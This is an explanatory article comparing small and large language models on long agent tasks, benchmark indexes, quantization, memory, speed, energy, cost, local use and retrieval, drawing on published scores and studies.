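When all the earlier answers were correct, larger models were more accurate, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Greater size therefore largely prevented accuracy from falling as tasks got longer, at least up to 100 turns. But adding wrong answers to the history made models of every size less accurate. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and suggest that it happens because models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with more errors.

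Reasoning mode removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have taught them to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation. The effect may also have disappeared because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each turn from scratch.

Two simpler remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier ones. Telling models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, until the extra text filled its context window, the maximum amount of text it can process. Rechecking barely helped the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the process.

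Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave each model many words at once and looked for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 and the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 could add up at most six words. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 managed over 100, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the steps were independent, accuracy per step would be about 99.95% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 99.99% for GPT-5.

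One objection to this test is that an agent would add up the numbers with a short program. Sinha and colleagues accept that their task leaves out much of what makes real work difficult, and that their measure gives no credit for correcting a mistake. They also reviewed records of failed attempts on three agent benchmarks, and estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are subjective, but they suggest that the problem isn't confined to addition.

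### What the Intelligence Index contains

Artificial Analysis' composite score, the Intelligence Index, now consists mostly of agent tasks. The current version, as Artificial Analysis describes it, combines nine tests.

| Test | Weight | Task | Limit on steps or turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 15% | Produce documents for simulated business projects | 500 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | Change real open-source software | 500 |
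| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | Do scientific research tasks on a command line | 1,000 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 10% | Do software, data and security tasks on a command line | 500 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 5% | Carry out office workflows across simulated apps | 50 |
| AA-Omniscience | 15% | Recall facts | Single answer |
| HLE-Diamond | 10% | Answer expert questions | Single answer |
| CritPt | 10% | Solve research-level physics problems | Not an agent test, but allows running code |
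| GDP.pdf | 5% | Answer questions about long documents | Single answer |

The first five tests make up 60% of the index. Several tests also have strict marking, which magnifies differences between models much as a long series of steps does. On both Terminal-Bench tests, one failed check fails the whole attempt. GDP.pdf averages about 13 criteria per task, and an answer must meet all of them. If the criteria were independent, a model that met 95% of them would pass 51% of the tasks, and one that met 85% would pass 12%.

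The index may understate how errors build up. AA-Briefcase simulates projects lasting several weeks, but the model does each task in a separate run. For later weeks, it may receive a standard set of completed work in place of its own. A mistake in the first week can't ruin the third, though it could in a real project.

### Small and large models on the index

The table gives scores that Artificial Analysis published in November and December 2026. Most scores for large open-weight models come from its Japanese-language comparison page, *オープンウェイトモデルの比較*.

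| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | 65 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 46 |
| Tencent Hy4 | 774 billion | 50 billion | 35 |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 40 billion | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.1 trillion | 52 billion | 26 |
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion, plus its lookup table | 3 billion | 25 |
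| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 20 |
| Beam 1.0 | 501 billion | 23 billion | 18 |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 4.2 billion | 4.2 billion | 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | 120 billion | 12 billion | 14 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 15 billion | 2.8 billion | 11 |

Qwen4-35B-A3B is 40 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, the best closed model, but 21 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model in the table. Using only the first comparison would make the effect of size look nearly twice as large as using the second. Even the 21-point gap reflects differences in training as well as size.

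The highest-scoring open-weight models are all very large, but size is a poor predictor of how the others score. Mistral Large 4 has over a trillion parameters and leads Qwen4-35B-A3B by only one point, which is too little to mean much when some of the tests have fewer than 100 tasks. Raschka breaks Mistral Large 4's score down into 40.6 for office work, 31.7 for general questions, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science, so a trillion parameters evidently don't guarantee good results on long technical tasks. Among smaller models, Meta's Muse Glimmer has twice as many parameters as MiniCPM5-15B but scores just 6, according to Artificial Analysis' December 2026 article on MiniCPM5-15B.

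The index also makes the weakest models look better than they are. Recall accuracy counts for 10% of the total, and avoiding hallucinations for another 5%. A model that declined every factual question would get all 5 points for avoiding hallucinations. The recall results given earlier are enough to calculate how much this test contributes.

| Model | Points from AA-Omniscience | Points from the other eight tests |
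|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10 | 55 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5 | 15 |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B | 6 | 9 |
| MiniCPM5-15B | 6 | 5 |

About half of MiniCPM5-15B's score on the index comes from a test of factual recall. Claude Fable 5.2 scores about six times as high on the whole index and about ten times as high on the other eight tests. MiniCPM5-15B recalls more facts than Qwen3.8 27B but does much worse on the other tests, so doing well at recall doesn't guarantee doing well on the rest, or vice versa.

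### How the choice of tests changes the gap

Changing the tests can make the same small model look much weaker. *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (Willison, August 2026) reported that the model was one point behind GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.7 trillion. On the current version of the index, Qwen 3.8 27B scores 20 and is 12 points behind GLM-5.3, which also has 753 billion parameters. GLM-5.3 is newer than GLM-5.2, so the change of tests may not explain the whole difference.

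When Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 of its index in October, the gap between the best open-weight and closed models widened from 3 points to 12. The new tests probably explain much of that change. They are harder, and tests with private questions or answers now make up 60% of the index, so tuning to public tests helps less.

Artificial Analysis launched a second measure, the Progress Index, at the same time. Artificial Analysis describes it as a single scale on which people can compare models released years apart. It uses item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation behind a similar index:

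expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α is how sharply the test separates models, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 341 on the Progress Index and Nanbeige4.3-3B scores 281. If α is 0.05, Kimi would score 82% and Nanbeige 18% on a test with a difficulty of 311, halfway between the two models. On a much harder test, with a difficulty of 401, they would score about 5% and 0.2%. The same difference in capability produces a gap of 64 percentage points on the first test and less than 5 on the second.

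The two indexes show very different spreads partly because the Intelligence Index averages scores on tests hard enough to separate the best models, so weaker models bunch together near the bottom. Scores from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* and its pages on smaller models show that the Progress Index spreads these weaker models out.

| Comparison | Gap on the Intelligence Index | Gap on the Progress Index |
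|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3 | 14 | 18 |
| GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 27B | 12 | 20 |
| Qwen3.8 27B and Nanbeige4.3-3B | 5 | 22 |
| Nanbeige4.3-3B and K2 Horizon 3.7B | 7 | 42 |

The Progress Index has an arbitrary zero point, so percentages and ratios of its scores mean nothing. A Progress Index score of 341 is only 21% more than 281, while an Intelligence Index score of 46 is three times 15, but this doesn't show that small models are closer to large ones on the Progress Index. The Progress Index is more useful for comparing small models with each other. The Intelligence Index gives a better idea of how often a model will succeed at hard tasks.

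### Training and size on agent tasks

Some models do as well as much larger ones from the same maker. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 180 billion parameters and scores 320 on the Progress Index, while the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8 scores 318. The thirteenfold difference in size has no visible effect on these scores, perhaps because the two models differ in design or training.

Reasoning can also matter as much as size. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, Qwen3.8 27B scores 303 with its highest reasoning setting, 283 with its lowest and 262 with reasoning off. The 41-point difference between the highest setting and no reasoning is slightly larger than the 38-point gap between the model's best score and Kimi K3.1 Pro's. With reasoning off, Qwen3.8 27B scores well below Nanbeige4.3-3B, a reasoning model less than a sixth of its size. The index covers more than agent tasks, but these results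 fit what Sinha and colleagues found about reasoning on long tasks.

Models of similar size can also perform very differently. SWE-bench Pro tests whether an agent can make changes to real software projects. Alibaba Cloud reports a score of 49.5 for its Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, 44.6 for that model's predecessor of the same size, and 13.8 for Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Alibaba has an interest in favoring its own models and may not have used the best settings for Gemma, but poor settings alone seem unlikely to explain a 36-point gap.

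Inkling 2 Small is the clearest sign that agent skills can improve without much new knowledge. Artificial Analysis reports that it scored 18 points higher than Inkling Small on the Intelligence Index. Its score rose from 5% to 46% on AutomationBench-AA and from 5% to 25% on FrontierCode, but its factual recall, as noted earlier, barely improved.

| Source of the gain | Points added to the index |
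|---|---|
| AA-Briefcase | 4.6 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 3.0 |
| AutomationBench-AA | 2.1 |
| HLE-Diamond | 1.7 |
| Fewer hallucinations | 1.7 |
| More accurate recall | 0.2 |

Three agent tests accounted for more than half of the gain, and better recall accounted for almost none. The new model also writes about four times as many tokens per task, so some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning. These results are not evidence about small models, because Inkling 2 Small is not a small model despite its name.

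These results suggest that training for agent tasks can outweigh even a tenfold difference in size, which rarely happens with factual recall. But size still matters. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, larger models from the same family consistently lasted longer, and the best open-weight model on the index is also the largest in the table. If a small and a large model get the same agent training, the larger one should still make fewer mistakes on long tasks.

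## Why smaller models are attractive: memory, speed, cost and control

A small model nearly always needs less memory than a large one. It is usually also faster and cheaper, but this is less predictable because the cost of a task also depends on how much the model writes and how busy the hardware is.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory for a model's parameters, in bytes, is

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

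A model with 27 billion parameters needs 54 GB of memory to hold them at 16 bits each, the usual precision of a released model, and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB at 16 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre card, has 80 GB, so the smaller model fits on one card even at 16 bits. The larger one needs at least 25 cards at 16 bits, or 7 at 4 bits.

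The model also needs memory for its cache, which grows with every token the model reads or writes. The totals below come from the sizes that *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer and colleagues, 2025) lists for Alibaba's Qwen3 family.

| Memory in use | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters at 4 bits | 2.5 GB | 18.0 GB | 7.2 |
| Parameters and one 30,000-token answer | 6.6 GB | 25.3 GB | 3.8 |
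| Parameters and 16 such answers at once | 68.4 GB | 135.2 GB | 2.0 |

The larger model has eight times as many parameters, but its cache is less than twice as big. For a company that serves many users with long reasoning, choosing the smaller model therefore saves much less memory than one would expect from the parameter counts.

Cache size also depends on the model's design. Qwen3.8 27B needs only about 2.3 GB for 32,000 tokens, according to Migdał, in *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*, a test published by the company Quesma. That is less than a third of what Qwen3-32B needs. With a 17 GB file, the model and 64,000 tokens of context fit on a 24 GB gaming card. Epoch's estimate from August 2025 allowed 6.6 GiB for just 8,000 tokens, so its limits are too strict for models like this one. Even so, it is wise to leave some room. The similar Qwen3.6 27B took up to 30 GB at 4 bits and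 45 GB at 8 bits in Migdał's *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*

### Total parameters for memory, active parameters for speed

To produce a token, the hardware has to read every parameter it uses from memory. When one person is using the model, this usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so the top speed is roughly

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active parameters.

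Suppose the memory delivers 1,000 GB per second. A dense 27-billion-parameter model at 4 bits reads 13.5 GB per token, so it can generate at most 74 tokens per second. An MoE model at the same precision, with 35 billion total and 3 billion active parameters, reads 1.5 GB per token, so its limit is about 670 tokens per second. But all its parameters still take up 17.5 GB of memory.

The difference is smaller on hosted services. Artificial Analysis lists speeds of about 103 tokens per second for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B and 51 for Qwen3.8 27B, a factor of two instead of nine. One likely reason is that hosts process many requests together, so they can read a dense model's parameters once for the whole batch. With an MoE model, the requests in a batch may use different experts, and the host may have to read most of them.

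If an MoE model doesn't fit on the graphics card, the user can keep some of its parameters in the computer's ordinary memory, which is slower. This makes a large model usable on modest hardware but doesn't reduce the total memory required. *Qwen4's architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that Alibaba designed Qwen3.8-Flash-Next with this setup in mind. The 180 billion parameters given earlier for this model probably include a lookup table like Qwen4's.

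### What quantization does to a model

Most quantization methods divide the parameters into small groups, often of 128, and give each group its own scale. They then round each parameter to one of a few evenly spaced values, 16 with 4 bits or 4 with 2 bits. If the 4-bit values are 0.01 apart, a parameter of 0.034 becomes 0.03. With 2 bits, the values might have to be 0.04 apart to cover the same range, so the same parameter would become 0.04.

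The scales also take up space, and many files keep sensitive parts of the network at higher precision, so a "4-bit" file averages more than 4 bits per parameter. The table shows this for the Qwen3.8 27B files that Migdał tested on GPQA Diamond, IFBench (following instructions) and Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line agent tasks).

| File | Size | Bits per parameter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 55 GB | 16 | Matched Alibaba's published scores |
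| 8-bit | 29 GB | 8.6 | No clear loss; not run on Terminal-Bench |
| 4-bit | 17 GB | 5.0 | No clear loss on any test |
| 2-bit | 10.7 GB | 3.2 | Unchanged on IFBench, somewhat lower on the others |
| Smallest 1-bit | 6.2 GB | 1.8 | Below random guessing on GPQA Diamond |

The 1-bit model did worse when it reasoned for longer, because it more often ran out of tokens before answering. Elsewhere in the table, "no clear loss" means only that any loss was too small for these tests to detect. Terminal-Bench 2.1, for example, has only 89 tasks.

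### Whether facts or reasoning suffer first

Li's recall test has far more questions, which makes small losses easier to see. In *Quantization hurts knowledge nonlinearly*, Migdał ran it on 55 quantized versions of Qwen3.6 27B. The original model answered 47% of the questions correctly on average. Versions above 20 GB, which use about 5 bits per weight or more, did just as well. Scores fell at 3 bits and fell faster at 2 bits, and the most obscure facts were lost first.

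The same model's drawings of pelicans on bicycles, which it writes as code, showed no damage at 4 bits or more. At 3 bits, the difference was so small that it appeared only when Migdał averaged over many drawings. Factual accuracy therefore fell more than drawing quality, although drawing quality is much harder to measure.

An academic study by Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, supports the finding about obscure facts. They tested four models with the activations (the intermediate values that a network computes) rounded to 4 bits. At the best settings, accuracy on factual questions fell by 10–23% of its original value, while scores on CoQA, where a short passage contains the answer, fell by at most 6%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of the other three models knew as one that they all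 knew. Only the parameters are rounded in Migdał's files, so this isn't a direct replication, but the conclusions held when Sathyanarayanan and Xu also rounded the parameters to 4 bits.

Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, which tested 11 compression methods on three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Mild compression affected popular and obscure facts about equally, and where the effects differed, popular facts tended to lose a larger share of their accuracy. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) points out that Wu and colleagues measured popularity by Wikipedia page views, which is not the same as how often something appears in training. Guessing may also matter. If a model gets some questions about obscure people right by guessing a common occupation, compression will do little harm to those answers.

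Wu and colleagues also found that compressed models often stayed confident in answers that had become wrong. A system that relies on the model's own confidence to catch errors therefore needs retesting after quantization.

Evidence on reasoning is also mixed. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, fitted equations to 293 quantized configurations. In simplified form,

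−ln(accuracy) = constant × (log₂ bits)^β,

where accuracy is corrected for guessing and the constant depends on model size and other settings. For Qwen3, β was −0.96 for recall and −1.36 for reasoning, so reasoning was more sensitive to the number of bits. If a model scores 60% on both at 4 bits, the equations predict about 53% for recall and 50% for reasoning at 3 bits. For Llama 3, the two values of β were almost the same, at −1.60 and −1.65.

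The losses can be much larger on hard reasoning problems. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, quantized Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with four methods. The model's average on reasoning tests fell by 5 to 27 points, but its average on general tests, such as common-sense questions and MMLU-Pro, fell by only 1 to 3. None of the general tests measured recall alone, so the study doesn't show that quantization harms factual recall less than reasoning. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), one model's AIME score fell from 45.6% to 30.0% at 3 bits, but the damage was again hard to see on an easier test, GSM8K, where its score fell by only a point.

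So quantization doesn't always harm factual recall before reasoning. Which suffers first seems to depend on the model, the method and the difficulty of the test. The findings are more consistent that quantizing to 4 bits does little harm with a good method. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Through a Compressed Lens* that factual recall fell only modestly at 4 bits and hardly at all at 8. On Lian and colleagues' reasoning tests, Qwen3-4B lost less than 2 points at 4 bits with every method except simple rounding.

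Smaller models also tend to lose more accuracy at low precision, which removes part of their memory advantage. At 3 bits, Qwen3-30B-A3B lost between 0 and 10 points on the tests where Qwen3-4B lost up to 27. *ThinkBit* (2026) tested the smallest published 2-bit versions of three Qwen3 models on 500 problems from MATH. Qwen3-14B scored 85.2%, Qwen3-8B 35.2% and Qwen3-1.7B 1.0%. The paper's own 2-bit versions, which received further training to work at low precision, did much better, scoring 94.8%, 92.2% and 73.0% respectively.

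Quantization can also make a model write more. Lian and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B's reasoning became about 5–12% longer at 4 bits, again excluding simple rounding, and 25–290% longer at 3 bits. On one set of problems, the 4-bit model wrote each token faster than the original but took 292 seconds rather than 285. Raising the output limit may not help a badly damaged model. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that raising it from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens improved the accuracy of 16-bit models but not of 2-bit ones.

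### A larger model at fewer bits, or a smaller one at more

A 17 GB file can hold 27 billion parameters at about 5 bits each or 8.5 billion at 16 bits each. For factual recall, the larger model is clearly the better choice. Li's fitted line predicts a score of about 47% for a typical 27-billion-parameter model and 39% for one with 8.5 billion. Qwen3.6 27B lost little of its recall when quantized to about 5 bits.

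For mathematics, a smaller model at higher precision may make better use of memory than a larger one at lower precision. Kim and colleagues compared Qwen3 models of six sizes at 4, 8 and 16 bits, counting the memory used by both parameters and cache. Larger models at 4 bits generally made the best use of memory on GPQA Diamond, but on the AIME 2025 mathematics problems the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits consistently beat the 14-billion one at 4 bits. The 32-billion model at 4 bits (18.0 GB) also did worse than the 14-billion one at 8 bits (15.5 GB).

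The result on AIME may not hold for other quantization methods, because Kim and colleagues tested only GPTQ. In Lian and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B scored between 50% and 80% on AIME 2025 at 4 bits, depending on the method, compared with 76.7% for the original model. Some of that spread is noise from a single run on 30 problems. In Srivastava and colleagues' sorting tests, described earlier, a 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits also did better than an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter one.

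It therefore makes sense to start with the largest model that fits at 4 or 5 bits per parameter, and to compare it with a smaller one at 8 bits if the work involves long calculations. Going below 3 bits is risky unless the maker trained the model for it. For models trained that way, *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) calculates that the best use of 8 GB is a larger model at 1 or 2 bits, so this advice could change as more makers release such models.

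### Computation depends on how much a model writes

Apart from the extra work for long contexts, described earlier, the computation for a model's output is roughly

2 × active parameters × tokens.

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis published the number of tokens that several small models wrote while taking an older version of its Intelligence Index. (Scores on that version are much higher than on the current one.)

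| Model | Reasoning mode | Score | Output tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | On | 42 | 98 million | 5.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gemma 4 31B | On | 39 | 39 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | On | 37 | 100 million | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Off | 37 | 25 million | 1.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gemma 4 31B | Off | 32 | 7.1 million | 0.4 × 10¹⁸ |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | On | 31 | 73 million | 0.6 × 10¹⁸ |

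Gemma 4 31B is larger than Qwen3.5 27B but needed less than half the computation because it generated less text. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B has the most parameters in the table, yet needed a ninth as much computation as Qwen3.5 27B.

Turning reasoning off cut computation by about 75% for Qwen3.5 27B and 80% for Gemma 4 31B, and lowered their scores by 5 and 7 points respectively. A larger model with reasoning off can also replace a smaller one with reasoning on. Gemma 4 31B without reasoning scored about the same as Gemma 4 26B-A4B with reasoning, used slightly less computation and wrote about a tenth as many tokens, so users would probably wait less for an answer.

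Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) compares two of the company's models at several levels of reasoning effort. Inkling has 975 billion total parameters and 41 billion active ones. Inkling-Small is small only relative to Inkling, with 276 billion total and 12 billion active. Inkling-Small scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam at every effort level, with a best score of 31.6% against Inkling's 29.7%. On GDPval-AA, a test of office work, it scored slightly higher with 23,000 tokens per task than Inkling did with 28,600, and by the formula above it used less than a quarter of the computation.

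Inkling-Small shows that a model can need much less computation than its predecessor, in this case Inkling, without losing reasoning ability. The comparison doesn't show that the smaller size caused the improvement, because Inkling-Small is newer and its makers improved the training recipe, partly by using Inkling as a teacher. Inkling kept its lead in knowledge and did better on a banking task, with 23.7% against 15.5%.

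The formula also leaves out the cost of input, which can be most of an agent's bill. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling 2 Small* (2026) reports that Inkling 2 Small costs $1.18 per task on the current index, up from $0.20 for Inkling Small. Inkling 2 Small writes about 150,000 tokens per task, which cost $0.15 at $1 per million. Most of the remaining $1.03 presumably pays for input, since an agent rereads its growing history at each step. A model that finishes in fewer steps could therefore be cheaper even at a higher price per token.

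### Measured energy and delay

Parameter counts are a poor guide to energy use. *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (Yang and Armour, 2026) measured the electricity that graphics cards used while running 86 models, with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters, on seven benchmarks. The tests covered 134 configurations, counting reasoning modes separately. Energy use correlated weakly to moderately with active parameters (0.28 to 0.52, where 1 is a perfect correlation) and more strongly with the number of tokens written (0.70 to 0.79).

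In one comparison on the same card, IBM's 30-billion-parameter Granite 4.2 with reasoning averaged 77.6 on the benchmarks and used 1,307 watt-hours per run. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B without reasoning averaged 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours. Granite used about 27 times as much energy for a slightly lower score, although the two models are similar in total size.

For models that can run with or without reasoning, turning it on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 and typically raised the score by 4.5 points. In eight of the 44 comparisons, the score was lower with reasoning on, partly because more answers hit the output limit. Storing parameters in an 8-bit format cut energy use by about a quarter with no measurable loss in the average score.

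Long answers also take more energy per token, because the hardware can handle fewer requests at once as the cache fills up. In runs of up to 128,000 tokens, the last part of the output took 2.0 to 4.9 times as much energy per token as the first 8,000 tokens. A small model that reasons for much longer to make up for its size therefore loses some of its advantage.

These measurements are more useful than estimates based on size alone. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) assumes that energy per token rises in proportion to parameters, and estimates about 0.37 joules for a 120-billion-parameter model. Scaling that estimate to 235 billion parameters gives 0.73 joules. Yang and Armour measured about 3 joules for Qwen3-235B-A22B, even though only 22 billion of its parameters are active. The figures cover different hardware and workloads, so they don't show that the method is wrong by a fixed amount.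 Public figures for energy per query also differ by more than a factor of ten, as *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes, partly because queries vary widely in length and an average doesn't show this.

The length of the answer also has the largest effect on delay. On a data-centre card, Kim and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B took 138 seconds to write 6,000 tokens at 16 bits. At 4 bits it wrote 10,000 tokens in 130 seconds, so cutting the bits by three quarters made it only about 1.8 times as fast. A smaller model that reasons for longer can be both slower and less accurate than a larger one, as the 1.7-billion-parameter model with 18,000 tokens of reasoning was compared with the 4-billion-parameter model with 10,000.

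### Renting, owning and idle time

Prices don't follow size closely either. Artificial Analysis lists about $0.47 per million tokens for Qwen3.8 27B and $0.56 for Qwen3.6 35B-A3B, which has only a ninth as many active parameters. Migdał paid several dollars per million output tokens to run Qwen3.8 27B on rented graphics cards. The cheapest hosts charge about $0.10 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters.

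Batching probably explains much of that difference. A busy host spreads the cost of its hardware across many customers, while someone who rents a card pays for all of it even when it is handling few requests or none. Migdał adds that pricing strategy and popularity could also play a part. Quantization from 16 bits to 4 bits lowered the cost of renting graphics cards for one run of Terminal-Bench from $804 to $502.

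For someone who buys hardware, the purchase price matters much more than electricity. Yang and Armour estimate that cards with the throughput of one RTX PRO 6000, a 96 GB workstation card, cost roughly $24,000 to $34,000 second-hand. Running them continuously for a year would use $500 to $1,700 of electricity. The cost of an hour of actual work is

P / (T × u) + e,

where P is the purchase price, T the hardware's lifetime in hours, u the share of that time it is busy, and e the cost of electricity per hour.

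Suppose the hardware costs $30,000 and lasts three years, and electricity costs 11 cents an hour. An hour of work then costs about $1.25 if the hardware is always busy, and about $11.50 if it is busy 10% of the time. If similar hardware could be rented only when needed for $3 an hour, buying would be cheaper if the hardware were busy more than about 40% of the time. This leaves out staff, cooling and the rest of the computer, which would raise that threshold, and any resale value, which would lower it.

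Energy figures also depend on idle time. Yang and Armour kept their cards fully loaded and warn against applying the results to lighter use. They cite Google's finding that serving its models took about 1.7 times the energy used by the active chips alone, counting idle capacity, other computer parts and data-centre overheads.

A small company with occasional requests will usually pay least with a hosted model charged by the token, even a fairly large one. But someone who already owns a suitable laptop can run a smaller model on it and pay only for electricity, though this also takes time. Artificial Analysis points out that Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B can both run on a MacBook when quantized. Small size itself saves money here, because no ordinary laptop can hold a trillion-parameter model.

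### Private data, offline use and control

Many people run small models for reasons other than price. A hospital may not want to send patient records to an outside company, for example, or a ship may have no reliable internet connection. Running a model locally solves both problems, but this depends mainly on open weights. A small closed model on a company's servers still requires sending data to that company over the internet. An organisation with enough hardware can run even an open trillion-parameter model itself, and small size makes local use affordable for people who have only a laptop or one graphics card.

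A model's name doesn't show whether its weights are available. Thinking Machines released Inkling-Small's weights, but launched Inkling 2 Small as a closed model and promised to release its weights later. The Next Web reports that the licence for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next may not qualify for the open-source exemption in the European Union's AI Act, so a company may have legal duties even if it can download the model.

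A local model keeps questions and documents private only if the surrounding software doesn't send them elsewhere, for instance by searching the web or uploading logs. Running an open model on a rented cloud server keeps the data from the model's maker, but the user still has to trust the cloud company.

A small model's weak factual recall also matters more offline. The model can't look up missing facts on the internet, though it can still search documents stored on the device.

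A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it, so test results stay valid and a working system won't break because the maker updates or withdraws the model. But the user has to keep a copy of the exact files. Unsloth, which publishes many quantized models, replaced several of its Qwen3.8 27B files on August 19, 2026, and most of the files that Migdał tested are no longer available. An unchanged model also keeps its faults, and its knowledge goes out of date.

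Open weights let the user train the model further without needing any permission beyond the licence. Some companies offer fine-tuning as a hosted service, but customers who cannot download the resulting model can use it only while the service continues. Size matters more for training than for running a model, because standard methods that update every parameter need roughly 16 bytes per parameter, plus working memory. That is about 64 GB for a 4-billion-parameter model, which may just fit on one data-centre card, and 16,000 GB for a 1-trillion-parameter model. Methods that train only a small set of added parameters need far less, but they still have to hold the original model in memory.

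## Making up the shortfall with retrieval, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts

A user can make up for some of a small model's weaknesses without switching to a larger one. The right remedy depends on why the model fails.

| Reason for failure | Remedy | What still has to go right |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't know a fact | Retrieval | The search finds the fact, and the model reads it correctly |
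| It makes mistakes in calculation | A calculator or code | The model chooses the right calculation |
| It handles a particular kind of task badly | Fine-tuning | The training examples resemble the real work |
| It solves a problem only sometimes | Repeated attempts | Something recognizes the correct answer |

A larger model can use the same aids, so a test of whether they close the gap has to give them to both models. If the small model alone has them, the test shows only whether it can replace a large model that lacks them.

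### How retrieval works and where it fails

A retrieval system first splits documents into passages and indexes them. A keyword index records which words each passage contains. The main alternative uses a separate neural network to turn each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. When a user asks a question, the system finds the passages that best match the question, often reranks them with a slower but more accurate method, and adds the top few to the prompt for the model to use in its answer.

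Retrieval can fail because the collection does not contain the answer, the search returns the wrong passage (for example, one about another person with the same name), or the model misreads the right passage. Only the last failure depends on the model that writes the answer.

Retrieval should help most with rare facts, which small models tend to lack. Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tested this on ten models with 14,000 questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. On the 4,000 questions about the least-known subjects, size made little difference. GPT-Neo scored 15% with 6 billion parameters and 16% with 20 billion, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. With one retrieved paragraph per question, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters did better on these questions than GPT-3 did without retrieval.

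Retrieval sometimes made large models worse on popular subjects, because a misleading paragraph could cause a wrong answer where the model would have been right without it. Mallen and colleagues therefore retrieved text only for subjects below a popularity threshold. This improved accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

### OpenBallast's collection of facts

OpenBallast, a 2026 project, tested how far a file of facts could close the gap between newer models. *ballast t0*, the page for its main collection, describes 197 million statements about 25 million subjects, taken from Wikidata and compressed to 1.5 GB. The project gave Google's Gemma 4 models about 50,000 questions, with and without these facts.

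| Model | Alone | With facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 60.8 | 86.8 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66.2 | 91.0 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 68.3 | 91.0 |

The gap between the smallest and largest models shrank from 7.5 points to 4.2, and the gap between the two largest disappeared. OpenBallast found a bigger change for Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, whose scores rose from 32–54% to 77–83%. It concludes that gaps between model sizes are mostly gaps in memorized facts. That is a fair reading of these results, but all the questions were factual, so the results can't show how much of the gap in other abilities has the same cause.

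The conditions were also very favourable. *ballast evalsets*, which documents the questions, explains that the tester put the facts about the correct subject in the prompt, so retrieval could not fail. The questions were multiple-choice. One asks for George Rankin's occupation and offers "politician" alongside seven alternatives such as "guitarist" and "diplomat". With a line in the prompt giving his occupation as politician, the model only has to match that word to an option. The project also generated some of the questions from the collection, so it was certain to contain their answers.

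However, the models had probably seen the sources of many of the older questions in training, which would raise their scores when they weren't given the facts and make the gain look smaller.

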